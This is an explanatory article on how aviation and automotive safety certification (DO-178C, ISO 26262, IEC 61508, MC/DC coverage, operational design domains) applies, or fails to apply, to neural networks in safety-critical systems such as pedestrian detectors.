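# Testing, verifying and understanding learned models in safety-critical software

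## Software 2.0 and what certification asks of software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can contribute to death, injury or serious damage. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, keeps car wheels from locking under braking, runs ventilators and shuts down nuclear reactors. For decades people have written nearly all of it as explicit instructions, and the rules for approving it were developed for code of that kind. A reviewer can read hand-written code, compare it with a written specification and test it branch by branch. Engineers now also want to use neural networks in these systems, above all for perception, because nobody knows how to write adequate instructions for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. A neural network is a large arithmetic formula whose constants, called weights, come from an automatic procedure run on examples. It is not obvious what evidence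 about such a formula should satisfy an assessor.

### Karpathy's essay

The name for this kind of software comes from *Software 2.0* (2017) by Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who formerly directed self-driving development at Tesla. Karpathy argued that neural networks are a new way of making programs, not just another statistical tool. In the old way, which he called Software 1.0, a programmer writes source code and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. In Software 2.0, the source code is the dataset together with the network's architecture, meaning the number, kind and arrangement of its layers. Training serves as the compiler, and the finished weights are the binary.

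A network's architecture fixes a family of possible programs, one for each setting of the weights, and training searches that family. From some initial setting, the training procedure runs examples through the network, measures the error against the right answers, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. No person writes or edits the weights, and a typical network had millions of them when Karpathy was writing. If the network fails on some rare case, the developers collect more labelled examples of that case and train again. Karpathy therefore expected programming teams to split, with most people curating data and a few maintaining the conventional code around the training.

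The comparison with a compiler is imperfect because a compiler should preserve the meaning of the source code, which engineers can check, whereas training only makes a network's outputs approximate those in its examples. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee observes that training rarely reaches zero error even on those examples, and that doing so would guarantee nothing about new inputs.

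Several of the benefits Karpathy claimed matter to safety engineers. Each pass through a typical network takes the same number of arithmetic operations and the same amount of memory whatever the input, so running time hardly varies and an endless loop is almost impossible. An engineer also has only a handful of routines to get right, because the network consists, to a first approximation, of two operations repeated many times: matrix multiplication and ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

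Programmers of safety-critical code work to obtain the same properties by hand. Goodloe's NASA paper *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* describes coding guidelines that forbid dynamic memory allocation (claiming memory while the program runs) and recursion (a routine that calls itself), because both make it hard to bound the resources a program will use. A network meets these restrictions with almost no extra effort. But the restrictions only concern resources, so a network that processes every image in the same time and memory can still fail to detect a pedestrian.

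Other items on Karpathy's list are less clearly advantages to a safety assessor. He liked being able to remove half of a network's channels, retrain it, and get a program that runs twice as fast and works "a bit worse", but an assessor would need to know on which inputs it got worse. He also liked that developers can train two networks jointly to form one optimal whole, whereas safety engineers usually want boundaries between parts so that a fault in one doesn't spread to the others.

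Karpathy conceded several limitations. It is very hard to tell how a large network works, which he thought would often force a choice between a less accurate model that people understand and a more accurate one that they do not. Networks can fail silently, for instance by absorbing biases from their training data. They are also open to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network get them wrong. He expected Software 2.0 to spread wherever developers can evaluate a program repeatedly and cheaply. That condition is another limit, though he did not present it as one, because developers cannot use plane crashes for this kind of evaluation.

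The usual rules apply to code that an AI model writes. If an engineer asks a language model for a routine in C, a colleague can read the code, reject it, link it to a requirement and test it. In a later talk Karpathy added a "Software 3.0", which Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, summarises as programming a language model in English, with the prompt as the source code. The model that carries out the prompt is still a set of learned weights. Certification is harder when learned weights stay inside the finished product and help decide what it does.

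### Hazards, requirements and levels

Safety engineers treat safety as relative rather than absolute. The National Academies define risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and safety as risk below a level that society tolerates. Safety engineers start from hazards, the conditions that could lead to harm.

A simplified example will help explain the remaining terms. Thrust reversers redirect a jet engine's exhaust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. A reverser that opens in flight could cause a crash, so opening in flight is a hazard. To control this hazard, engineers might write a requirement that the reversers open only if the pilot has pulled the lever (condition A) and either the left main wheels (B) or the right main wheels (C) are carrying weight. A programmer then writes a line of code containing the expression "A and (B or C)".

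The assurance level sets how much evidence that line needs, based on how bad its failure would be. Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, defines five software levels, from A for catastrophic consequences down to E for none. Engineers also call these development assurance levels (DAL). Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), whose letters run the other way, from A as the mildest to D as the strictest. Industrial equipment has safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 up to 4, with 4 the strictest.

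Certification evidence falls into a few familiar kinds in every industry. In a review, someone checks the requirements, design and code for mistakes; at the higher levels, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. Traceability means documented links, in both directions, between each requirement and the code and tests that satisfy it. The links from code back to requirements expose code that serves no requirement and so should not be there.

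Verification shows that an item meets its stated requirements. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for NASA, adds that the software must do what its designers intended, completely and correctly, and nothing they did not intend. Validation checks whether the requirements and the finished system serve the purpose safely. Suppose an aircraft touches down so gently on a wet runway that neither wheel sensor registers weight for several seconds. The pilot pulls the lever and nothing happens. Verification would find no fault, because the code meets its requirement. The requirement itself was wrong, and validation should have revealed that. In many industries developers gather all this into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

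Regulators usually approve the whole aircraft, car or device, not the software alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types, and its central rule on system safety applies to equipment as installed on the airplane. Software causes harm only through the system it is part of, so the same program can be harmless in one installation and lethal in another, depending on what it controls and what safeguards catch its errors. This is as true of a neural network as of the reverser code.

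### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's advisory circular on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), limits the probability of each failure condition according to its severity. The table lists these limits with the corresponding DO-178C levels and the number of objectives developers must meet at each level.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Upper limit, average per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
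|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | none | E | 0 |

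The billion-hour figure has a surprisingly rough origin, which the FAA traces to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. System-related accidents should therefore stay below one in ten million hours. Checking that total against every possible hazard proved impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

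10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The target thus applies to one failure condition of one system, not to the whole aircraft. The FAA also warns against relying on it too heavily. Except in very narrow circumstances, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable an engineer calculates it to be. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough to dismiss a failure that experience indicates can happen.

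The number makes sense for a hydraulic pump. Pumps wear out, manufacturers know roughly how often, and two independent pumps seldom fail on the same flight. Software does not wear out. It either contains a mistake or does not, and every copy contains the same mistake. The right input will trigger it in all of them at once, so a second computer running the same program gives no protection against it.

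Developers can't practically confirm a very low failure rate just by running the software. If failures occur at a constant rate λ and test inputs faithfully match real operation, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that λ is no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need that chance to fall to 5% at λ = 10⁻⁹, which takes about three billion hours without a failure. That is some 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on a thousand. Strictly, any change to the program restarts the count.

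Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. They extended the conclusion to fault-tolerant designs, which run several separately written versions of a program and depend on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is "relatively modest".

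Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues for measuring reliability in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he accepts that it won't be practical everywhere. He also worries that developers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk. His position is closer to the opposing one than it looks, because whether measurement is practical depends so much on the target. A claim of one failure in 10,000 hours needs about 30,000 failure-free hours of testing, which a thousand machines could finish in little more than a day, but a target of one failure in a billion hours makes measurement impractical.

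Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where failure would be worse. The 71 objectives at Level A are the software part of this. Meeting them does not establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and there is no accepted formula for converting one into the other. The best support for the method is aviation's safety record. The National Academies cite an airline-industry figure for 2022 of 0.11 for the fatality risk per million jet flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Pilots, maintenance and redundant hardware also contributed to this record, and the software behind it was overwhelmingly hand-written, so it is little direct evidence that a learned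 component would be safe.

### Four tests instead of eight

One Level A objective, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), shows how closely the rules fit hand-written code. Testers cannot try every input to a large program, so they need a way to judge whether they have tested enough. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 that nobody had defined an objective test measure of software quality, and that this explained the reliance on structural coverage, a measure of how much of a program's internal structure the tests exercise. Level C requires the tests to execute every statement. Level B also requires every decision to come out both true and false, and Level A adds MC/DC.

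In the reverser code, A, B and C are conditions, and the whole expression "A and (B or C)" is a decision. MC/DC requires each condition and each decision to take both values during testing, and every entry and exit point of the program to come into use. It further requires the tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of its decision. Three conditions allow eight combinations of true and false. Four of them are enough:

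| Test | A: lever pulled | B: weight on left wheels | C: weight on right wheels | May open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, so A affects the outcome on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C.

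Weaker criteria miss more errors. One such criterion requires each condition and the decision itself to take both values. Verifysoft's *Modified condition/decision coverage*, a page from a maker of testing tools, meets it for a decision of the same shape with two tests, one with every condition true and one with every condition false. If the reverser programmer had typed "A and B and C" by mistake, both tests would still pass, but the reversers would stay shut on any landing where one set of wheels touches down first. Test 1 in the table catches this error.

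MC/DC can also miss errors. If the programmer had written the expression so that exactly one set of wheels must carry weight, all four tests would pass, but the reversers would lock as soon as the aircraft settled on both sets. Only the missing fifth test, with all three conditions true, would expose the mistake. MC/DC is still useful because it tests a decision well with relatively few tests. According to LDRA, another toolmaker, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For six conditions, the minimum is 7 tests instead of 64.

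### Testability, verifiability, understandability

The testability of a program, whether the reverser code or a neural network, is how far running it on chosen inputs can show that it is safe. The reverser decision has eight possible inputs, so anyone can try them all. A program that reads camera images has more possible inputs than anyone could ever run, so its testers must argue from a sample.

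Verifiability is how far proof or other analysis can show that a program meets a stated requirement. Goodloe gives the usual form of such a requirement: if a condition ψ holds when the program starts, the program will finish in a state where a condition φ holds. Both conditions are easy to write down for the reversers. Analysis can't show that a program meets such a requirement if nobody can state φ, and it is hard to see what φ would be for "there is a pedestrian in this image".

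The remaining question, understandability, is how far a competent reviewer can tell from the software itself why it behaves as it does. Good answers to one question do not ensure good answers to the others. A table of eight unexplained entries can be tested completely even if no reader can say why the entries are what they are, and a long program's code can be clear even if every attempt at proof fails. Boykis (2017), replying to Karpathy's essay a month later, argued that the best way to understand software is to know how it is written and to have source code that one can change. In Karpathy's mapping the dataset is the source code, so a reviewer of a network does have source code to read and edit. But a reviewer who had looked at a million labelled images in the dataset would still not know what the weights compute.

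## Why rules written for source code do not fit trained weights

In a finished car, a neural network that finds pedestrians in the front camera's images consists of a program and a file of several million weights. People wrote the program, called the inference program, usually in a language such as C, and it may be only a few thousand lines long. It multiplies matrices, applies ReLUs and reports the places in the image where the final score exceeds a threshold. The same program would find dogs or read road signs if an engineer loaded a different file, so almost everything that makes the system a pedestrian detector is in the weights.

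The table goes through the main activities that safety standards demand of code and shows how each fares with the two parts.

| Activity | Inference program | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting requirements into smaller ones | Applies | Stops at "detect pedestrians" |
| Tracing requirements to code | Applies | One link to the whole file |
| Reviewing the code | Applies | Loses its meaning |
| Coding rules | Apply | Lose their meaning |
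| Unit tests | Apply | Apply, but some nearly always fail |
| Structural coverage | Applies, but is very easy to achieve | Needs a new definition |
| Removing unused code | Applies | No reliable way to tell what is unused |

### From requirements to unused code

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems, covers software in Part 6, which expects engineers to refine the safety requirements until the description of each software unit is detailed enough to implement. Given the requirement "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres", a conventional programmer might specify a routine that finds edges, another that groups edges into upright shapes, and limits on the height of those shapes. An engineer who trains a network can divide the requirement by distance or lighting, but every part still contains the word "pedestrian", and further division never makes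 a part detailed enough for someone to work out a weight from it.

A trace link from the requirement can point only to the weights file as a whole. Many weights take part in every detection, so an engineer cannot say which of them serve detection at night and which serve the detection of children. Even if someone could separate the weights this way in one network, the separation might not survive retraining. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily.

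Code review doesn't work on trained weights because a reviewer can't tell from reading a weight whether it is correct. If file corruption changed a weight from 0.0713 to 0.0317, the reviewer would have no way to notice. A checksum would catch the corruption, but it wouldn't show whether 0.0713 was a good value in the first place.

The coding rules in ISO 26262 include giving each routine one entry and one exit, initialising variables, limiting the use of pointers and not using one variable name for several purposes. Programmers can follow all of these when writing an inference program, but a trained weight has no name and contains no pointers or jumps. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) notes that the rules exist to prevent faults and make code readable, and that both aims are just as relevant to a network. Salay and Czarnecki found no generally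 accepted set of design principles for achieving those aims in a network.

Unit testing carries over best to trained weights, because a tester can run a component without knowing what is inside it. Testers can check a matrix routine in the inference program by comparing its product of two small matrices with the exact answer, and they can check the weights of a pedestrian detector by running it on labelled images. But as Salay and Czarnecki read ISO 26262, every failed test is serious and needs individual assessment at all ASILs, since programmers can eliminate a software error once they know the input that causes it. If a detector finds 98% of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set, its developers would have to assess each of the 200 misses as a software error, even though there is no line of code they could correct to eliminate it.

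*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes workshops where engineers from the Swedish car industry asked whether they could treat a network's missed detections like hardware failures, for which ISO 26262 sets tolerable rates. A worn-out component fails at an unpredictable moment, but a network with fixed weights that misses an object in an image will miss it every time it processes that image. It will often miss the object in the next camera frame too, because that frame, taken a thirtieth of a second later, looks almost identical. Two misses in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the one in 2,500 pairs of frames that a 2% miss rate on separate photographs would imply if misses were independent.

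The workshop participants also asked whether a network counts as one software unit or as a larger component made of units. This matters because the standard limits the size of components so that assessors can understand each one separately. Salay and colleagues consider the extreme case, a network that turns raw camera images directly into steering commands, and conclude that the unit level "no longer exists" there. They recommend that the standard not encourage such designs, and that networks be used only for individual parts of an architecture that people have designed.

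Finally, under the standards, developers must account for code that serves no requirement, because it might run unexpectedly. This is routine for the inference program, where developers can, for example, delete library functions for layer types that the network doesn't have. In the trained network, however, a tester may find a ReLU that outputs zero on all 50,000 test images. It might be useless, or it might respond to wheelchairs, which appear in none of the test images. Deleting it and rerunning the same tests would not show which explanation is correct.

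### Full coverage from one image

Structural coverage shows the mismatch most clearly. The inference program might implement ReLU as "if x > 0 then y = x, else y = 0", inside a loop over every number in a layer. Hundreds of thousands of numbers from a single camera image pass through that line, some positive and some negative, so the decision is evaluated as both true and false. Because it contains only one condition, MC/DC requires nothing more. The loop's own decision, whether any numbers remain, is true many times and false at the end. The last decision compares a score with the threshold. If the detector scores many regions of the image and one of them contains a person, that decision is also evaluated as both true and false.

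One image can thus achieve MC/DC for nearly the whole program. A network that gives a single answer per image needs two images, one with a pedestrian and one without. The remaining branches handle damaged images and similar errors, and a few artificial inputs will reach them. Some programmers compute ReLU with the processor's "maximum" instruction instead of a branch, which leaves no decision in ReLU to cover.

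The four tests of the thrust-reverser code were informative because they exercised the decision that determined all of the code's behaviour. The detector's behaviour depends on its weights, and the decisions in its code are the same for every network of that design. Salay and colleagues describe a network's layers as a "generic execution layer". If an engineer replaced every weight with a random number, the detector would be useless, but the same image would probably still achieve full coverage.

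One could instead treat each ReLU in the network as a decision that is "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. The difficulty is then deciding how much coverage to require. For any given on/off pattern, the network computes a fixed weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. Each pattern is therefore a different formula, much as each path through a hand-written program is a different sequence of instructions. A network with only 300 ReLUs, tiny for image recognition, has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A tester who had run a billion images per second since the Big Bang would have run about 4 × 10²⁶. The weights make many of the patterns impossible, but a realistic detector still has far too many left to test.

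Aviation and automotive standards do not require tests to cover every path through hand-written code, so it would be unfair to require tests of a network to cover every pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. A weaker requirement is that each ReLU be on in some test and off in another, which a modest set of varied images will largely achieve. Researchers have proposed several measures of this kind, such as neuron coverage, and Salay and Czarnecki think they could serve the purpose of the existing rule. But a branch in hand-written code usually corresponds to a situation the programmer had in mind, so a tester who finds it unexecuted knows what to try next. Testers lack this guidance for an inactive ReLU, because nobody had a situation in mind for it.

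### A pedestrian in pixels

Most of these activities require a statement of what the component should do. Salay and Czarnecki write this specification as a condition on the input and a condition on the result, much as Goodloe does. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one rules out only some of the wrong outputs.

They try to specify what counts as a pedestrian. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright, is very probably a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it leaves out a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a sign. They suggest a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall. Even this modest condition is an estimate. The 2017 paper had used nine feet, and only that figure would have included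 Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, who stood 8 feet 11 inches.

Describing a pedestrian in terms of legs and arms also has a deeper fault, called the grounding problem. An engineer can write the description in formal logic, with symbols for "leg", "arm", "torso" and "connected". But the detector receives a grid of brightness values, and nobody can define these four concepts in brightness values any better than they can define "pedestrian".

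Other partial specifications avoid definitions. If a picture contains a pedestrian, it should still count as containing one after someone shifts the content a pixel to the right or adds snow. For a detector F and a change g, this means F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. Such a rule is valuable because it covers images that nobody has collected, but it only requires the detector to be consistent, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies it. Engineers may also use another neural network to add realistic snow, which makes the requirement itself depend on a learned component.

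Examples therefore have to define the rest of the requirement. A list of labelled images defines the right answer only for those images. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 brightness levels can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with about 24,000 digits, so even a billion examples cover practically none of them. The National Academies describe the data as the specification of a learned component and add that it will always be incomplete. Safety then depends on a smoothness assumption, that an input between two training examples should get an answer between theirs. The committee admits that it uses "between" informally. Averaging two photographs of pedestrians pixel by pixel produces a double exposure rather than an image of a third pedestrian, so the assumption needs a better notion of what lies between two images.

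Successful training also doesn't count as verification. Salay and Czarnecki observe that a trained model is correct by construction on its training set, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Checking it against the same examples therefore shows only that the training worked, and an assessor also needs evidence that the examples describe the hazard. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, concludes that specification must now cover the data and the learning process as well as the code.

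### Counting the methods that survive

The Waterloo researchers Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki quantified the mismatch. They identified 75 software techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, including 34 for individual units, and classified each unit-level technique as applicable to a learned component as it stands, applicable after adaptation, or not applicable.

Boundary value analysis (testing at the edges of the permitted input range) and guessing likely errors apply unchanged, because neither depends on what is inside the component. Fault injection also applies, since a tester can break connections or alter weights at random and watch the effect. A walk-through, in which colleagues step through the implementation together, needs adaptation. The rule about variable names doesn't apply. About 40% of the unit-level techniques did not apply, whether or not the standard strongly recommends them. The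 strongly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were mostly for the lower ASILs, where the risk is smaller.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed each requirement in Part 6, this time counting 83 methods. They treated the lack of a specification and the difficulty of reading the implementation as separate problems, and calculated the share of verification and testing methods that would still apply under each. They gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaged the results over the four ASILs.

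| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Testing requires only inputs and their correct outputs, so an unreadable implementation hardly limits it. A missing specification limits it severely, because nobody can then derive the correct outputs. Both problems limit verification, but unreadability limits it more. A pedestrian detector has both problems. Salay and Czarnecki give no figure for that combination, but it can't leave more usable methods than either problem alone, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain.

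These percentages are a few researchers' judgements about a list of methods, not measurements of how many dangerous errors each method would catch. A single good test campaign may be more useful than several naming rules. The assessment also used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. ISO published a second edition in 2018, but CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, still describes the standard as lacking specific guidelines for machine learning.

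Salay and colleagues proposed changing the standard rather than excluding learned components from cars. The standard would state the purpose of each technique instead of its details, for instance by requiring accepted ways of making an implementation clearer. This would remove a bias in the present wording, which also disadvantages mature languages that work differently from C. The assessor would still have to decide which techniques make a network clear enough.

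### Workshops and standards bodies

Practitioners reached similar conclusions in six workshops that Borg and colleagues held with partners including Volvo's car and truck companies. The workshops used a camera that detects animals on the road as an example. Participants could not say what the test coverage required by ISO 26262 means for a neural network, how much coverage would be enough, or which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements. Writing verifiable low-level requirements appeared to be among the greatest challenges.

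Borg and colleagues collected 64 papers on verifying and validating learning-based systems. Only two identified specifying requirements as a problem, and none of the proposed solutions addressed it. They also surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, of whom 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared for a future in which verifying such systems is commonplace. The respondents came partly from the project's own contacts and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey is better evidence that the industry was uneasy than of which problems are hardest. Borg and colleagues expected that closing the gap would probably require new standards, not revisions of the old one.

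In aviation, a NASA report summarised by Borg and colleagues had identified the same obstacles for adaptive systems. It treated producing a complete set of requirements as the hardest problem, and noted that aerospace verification relies heavily on coverage of source code, which has no clear interpretation for AI algorithms. Two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, then took up the question jointly. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021), also known as AIR6988, reviews the software, hardware and system standards for safety-critical airborne and ground equipment and assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development. It also outlines what a new standard would have to contain and the next steps towards writing one, which implies that the existing standards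 are not sufficient.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, is the parent of ISO 26262. Its Part 3 grades software techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the chipmaker Analog Devices' engineering blog, gives the usual reading of the 2010 edition, which is that AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and is neither recommended nor discouraged at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees. The guidance is also narrow, since the entry is called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and appears in a list of ways to design software that copes with faults. It is therefore a poor guide to how the standard's writers would have judged a pedestrian detector, though it does show how little they expected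 AI to do in 2010.

That edition is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next. The draft no longer uses the blanket entry as the main guide. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the new edition will apply to "software technology class I", and to class II only with additional requirements from a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Roughly, class I is AI that existing safety methods can handle, and class II is AI that needs extra ones. A pedestrian detector is unlikely to qualify for class I. In April 2026, ISO/IEC still listed one part of the companion document as a committee draft.

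### How much of the gap belongs to the task

Proponents of learned detectors can reply that hand-written vision code had no complete specification either. Before deep learning, engineers programmed colour analysis, edge extraction and shape matching by hand, and none of them could define a pedestrian in pixels. On this view, the difficulty comes from the task rather than from learning.

The reply is right about the top-level requirement. The difficulty disappears when the same method is applied to a different task. For example, a network trained to reproduce a table of numbers has a complete specification in the table itself. Salay and colleagues cite evidence from psychology that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian" and that people also need examples, so learning may be the appropriate method for exactly those tasks that nobody can specify.

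In their later report, Salay and Czarnecki turn this into a rule that developers should use conventional programming wherever they can specify a safety requirement completely. "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" is such a requirement, because radar or laser sensors can measure whether something is there. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, so the stricter requirement can sometimes replace the vaguer one about pedestrians. But a car that brakes for a drifting plastic bag risks being hit from behind, a danger that Borg's workshop participants also saw in false alarms. And if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to identify which one is a person.

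The reply is weaker below the top level. A programmer who writes a detector by hand must choose intermediate rules, which are exact even when they are wrong. If one of them discards shapes less than 1.2 metres tall, a reviewer can see that the detector will ignore small children. Salay and Czarnecki point out that everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians, so a reviewer can spot bad logic without a specification. A network may ignore small children just as consistently, but a reviewer cannot discover this by reading it. By Salay and Czarnecki's scores, which are a rough guide, half of the verification methods still apply to hand-written vision code, which is readable but has no specification, and about a quarter at most apply to a network. The scores for testing methods differ very little.

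The extra verification possible with hand-written code can establish only that the code implements its designer's idea of a pedestrian. A detector that passes every such check will still miss a wheelchair user if the designer didn't think of wheelchairs. ISO 26262 assumes a fully specified component, and neither hand-written pedestrian detection nor the network meets that assumption. The lack of a complete specification is therefore not a good reason to prefer hand-written code for recognising pedestrians. Being able to read the code is a good reason, but a limited one. The comparison doesn't give an assessor grounds to approve the network, because the network still doesn't meet the standard's assumption.

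## Training data, operating conditions and rare cases

Labelled examples take the place of a specification for a learned component, so an assessor has to judge the examples. Inspecting them one by one reveals little about what the dataset lacks. To find gaps, someone must first describe the conditions the system will meet and then compare the data with that description. Engineers call this description of the intended operating conditions the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the car industry, where the ODD of a motorway assistant might be "dry motorways, in daylight, up to 100 km/h".

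### Parameters and ranges

In aviation, an ODD is mostly a list of parameters with a permitted range for each and, where it matters, a statement of how often the values occur. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, include conditions outside the aircraft, such as ice or the brightness of a scene, and conditions of the aircraft itself, such as altitude and pitch. They also include the system's health, for example whether it must still work with a failed sensor. Their worked example is a learned function for take-off with two parameters:

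0 ≤ Mach number ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft.

The Mach number is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound, and the negative altitude allows for airports below sea level. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them or they missed a requirement and the omission will be discovered in service. Take-off data from below sea level is too scarce to train the network, so Kaakai and colleagues restrict it to altitudes of zero and above. The rest of the component must handle lower airports by other means.

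A missing parameter is harder to notice than a wrong range. If nobody lists the state of the runway, a take-off through slush at Mach 0.2 and 500 feet lies well inside the ODD, even though slush slows the aircraft and the training data may contain no examples of it. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that satisfies every stated range but that engineers would have excluded if they had listed one more parameter. Mistakes can also fall within the ranges. For example, an altitude of 3,000 metres entered as 3,000 feet looks valid.

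In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), engineers at the car supplier Bosch use the example of a single road intersection to argue that an ODD can only be a coarse description. A description for route planning needs the lanes, signs and road users. A description for a camera also needs the lighting, the weather and the colour and texture of everything in view, and at the pixel level the possibilities are practically infinite. The ODD is used to plan data collection, and recording on real roads then supplies much of the detail that nobody thought to specify.

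### Counting combinations

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks applicants to check that their data is complete, meaning that it contains every relevant combination of conditions, and representative, meaning that those combinations occur in the same proportions as in real operation. Its machine learning guidance suggests checking completeness by dividing the range of each parameter into intervals, which splits the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes, and counting the data points in each box.

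The number of combinations grows very quickly as conditions are added. Suppose the ODD of a pedestrian detector has eight conditions, including weather, light, clothing and the pedestrian's age, each with five possible values. That gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, and collecting even 100 images of each would take about 39 million images. Engineers can settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every value of each condition to occur at least once with every value of every other condition. Eight conditions form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, for a total of 700. Each scene covers 28 of these, so at least 25 scenes are needed, and 50 well-chosen scenes are enough. One of EASA's objectives anticipates pairwise coverage, according to Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance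 Systems*.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions at once. The data might include a child in a dark coat at noon, an adult in a dark coat at dusk and a child in a bright coat at dusk. These scenes cover every pair of "child", "dark coat" and "dusk", but none shows a child in a dark coat at dusk, who is probably the hardest to see. The eight conditions have 7,000 combinations of three values, and 50 scenes can contain at most 2,800 of them. A single image is also enough to cover a pair, however untypical that image is.

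*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from Stefani's group at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes an attempt to keep full combinations of parameters while making their number manageable. The method first merges related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. It then identifies which parameters depend on each other, removes combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divides what is left into intervals, called bins. The data is complete only if every remaining combination of bins contains at least one data point. Each empty combination specifies a new test scenario.

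Their case study is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice.

| Stage | Combinations |
|---|---|
| All five variables, divided into bins | 55,296,000 |
| After fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice | 192,000 |
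| After removing encounters judged unreachable or harmless | 76,416 |
| Of these, present in the data | 2,001 |

Part of the last reduction comes from the limit on how fast the system's own aircraft can climb or descend, which is 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. A near miss means passing within 100 feet vertically, so with ten seconds left, only height differences up to 100 + 533 = 633 feet can end in one. With more than 26 seconds left, the whole range of 1,500 feet above or below remains relevant. The rest of the reduction comes from dropping encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically.

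The data consisted of 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations but covered only 2.6% of the remaining combinations. Before the last reduction, it covered 6,455 of 192,000 combinations, or 3.4%. The researchers had not run those simulations with coverage in mind, so low coverage was to be expected, but it shows that a large dataset can still be far from complete.

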